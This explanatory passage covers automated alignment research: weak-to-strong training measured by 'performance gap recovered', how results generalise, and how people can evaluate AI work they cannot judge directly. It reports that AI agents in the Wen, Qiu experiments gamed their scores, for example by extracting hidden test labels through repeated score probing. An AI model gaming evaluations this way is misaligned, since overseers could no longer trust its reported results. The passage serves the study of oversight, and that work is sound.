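To study this, researchers use a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the more capable system. They measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

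$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here a_teacher is the weak model's accuracy and a_student is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels. The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the three are 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. If the student instead scores 58%, below its teacher, the PGR is −0.1.

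Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents search for better ways to train a model to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The weak and strong models were both small, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

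Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in judging code. The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results on code worse.

When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they tried only a simple way of asking it to choose between responses. But the agents' methods also tended to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

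The code task partly tested easy-to-hard generalisation, because the models trained on easy to medium problems and some of the test problems were harder. The lower PGR there could reflect this difference in difficulty or the strong model's weaker initial ability to judge code.

*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) examines how well training on one set of programming problems transfers to less similar ones. The gains shrank as similarity fell, and every method brought only limited improvement on the least similar problems. Using 256 training problems instead of 64 did not change this pattern. These tests varied similarity more than difficulty, so they do not settle how well training transfers to harder problems of the same kind.

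### Success that cannot be measured

To calculate a PGR, a researcher needs correct answers to measure both the student's accuracy and the ceiling, and a task that nobody can judge has no such answers. Suppose two training methods both score 0.9 on exam questions. On research proposals, one might teach a model to find promising ideas and the other to predict what reviewers like. If reviewers cannot tell promising ideas from ones they merely like, the two methods will look equally good.

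Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example about honesty. A developer wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether other models are honest, and trains it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look closely related, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn to predict the results of bad tests.

They also reject some apparent evidence that training on checkable tasks transfers to fuzzy ones. For example, models write well, but people can judge writing well enough to train models on it directly. Good writing is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on checkable tasks will do well on tasks people cannot judge.

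Experiments with small models also only approximate the real problem. The strong model may have been trained on text by people who understood the experiment's tasks, in which case the weak model's labels only have to bring out what the strong model has already learned. No such text exists for questions beyond human knowledge.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. Researchers could learn enough about how generalisation works to predict it without testing the target task. They could also improve their ability to judge that task through methods such as debate, which would bring back the problems with those methods. In the meantime, researchers can practise on research completed after a model's training data ends, because people know the results and the training data doesn't include them.

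### Judging how a system produced its work

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, as rubrics, critique and debate do. Process-focused evaluation examines the system that produced the work, for instance by studying how the system's behaviour generalises or what happens inside it.

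People already rely on evidence of an expert's competence and impartiality when they cannot judge the work itself. For example, a patient who cannot read a scan can still find out whether the radiologist has the right training, a good record and no financial interest in the diagnosis.

Carlsmith suggests automating testable research first and using it to make the rest easier to evaluate. In outline, the plan is:

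1. Use AI agents for empirical alignment research, where experiments can show whether an idea works.
2. Direct much of this work at methods for evaluating AI systems, including debate, studies of generalisation and tools for examining models' internal workings.
3. Use the improved methods to evaluate and train agents for conceptual research, such as deciding whether an argument about future systems is sound.

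Agents have improved weak-to-strong training, and agents in experiments by Chen and colleagues reduced known failures. Both results provide some evidence for the first step. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could later help train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, which would be an example of the third step. So far, there is little evidence that progress on testable research makes conceptual research easier to judge.

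The experiments by Wen, Qiu and colleagues also show why a developer should check how agents get their results, as well as the results themselves. Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks but could detect them by examining what the agents had done.

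They could easily follow those methods, but future research may be harder to follow. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work understandable as well as effective. An understandable explanation helps only if it accurately describes what the agent did.

Bowkis and colleagues question whether researchers can neatly separate testable work from judgement. An agent that looks for dangerous behaviour in a model must decide which behaviours to look for, how to provoke them and how to interpret the results. These small decisions affect later judgements about whether the experiments were valid, even if each experiment appears to have a clear result.

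Process-focused evaluation also has a generalisation problem. A developer can test an agent's honesty on questions with known answers, but must assume it will be just as honest on questions without them. People need a reason to believe that the evidence they examine would reveal a failure, as the post *Automation collapse* argues about testing.

Even a trustworthy process can produce a false result, such as the aspirin advice of a well-trained doctor in 1960.

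### What each proposal requires of the writer

None of these proposals requires the writer to produce a good answer, but each relies on some other ability.

| Proposal | What the writer must still be able to do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Models write or update the rubric | Recognise good answers, or know which models to trust | The rubric repeats the models' mistakes |
| Decomposition | Judge the parts and how they fit together | Sound-looking parts support a false conclusion |
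| Critique and debate | Check a specific objection | The more persuasive side wins |
| Training on easier or imperfectly graded tasks | Grade related tasks, and know that success on them will carry over | The model learns something that only looks similar |
| Process-focused evaluation | Recognise a reliable process and notice when it changes | Good behaviour in tests creates false confidence |

A developer can combine the proposals so that one makes up for another's weakness. For example, a critic could look for missing criteria in a model-written rubric, while researchers inspect how the trained model earns its score. This helps most if the methods fail for different reasons. If the rubric writer, critic and trained model all come from the same developer, they may all make the same mistake, and none of them would reveal it.

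All five also require people to know roughly where their competence ends. A developer has to decide which tasks are easy enough to grade directly, which objections a judge can check and which results need more scrutiny. The doctor of 1960 would have considered treating fever an easy task, and the model would have learned from the doctor's grades before anyone tried to supervise it on harder tasks.
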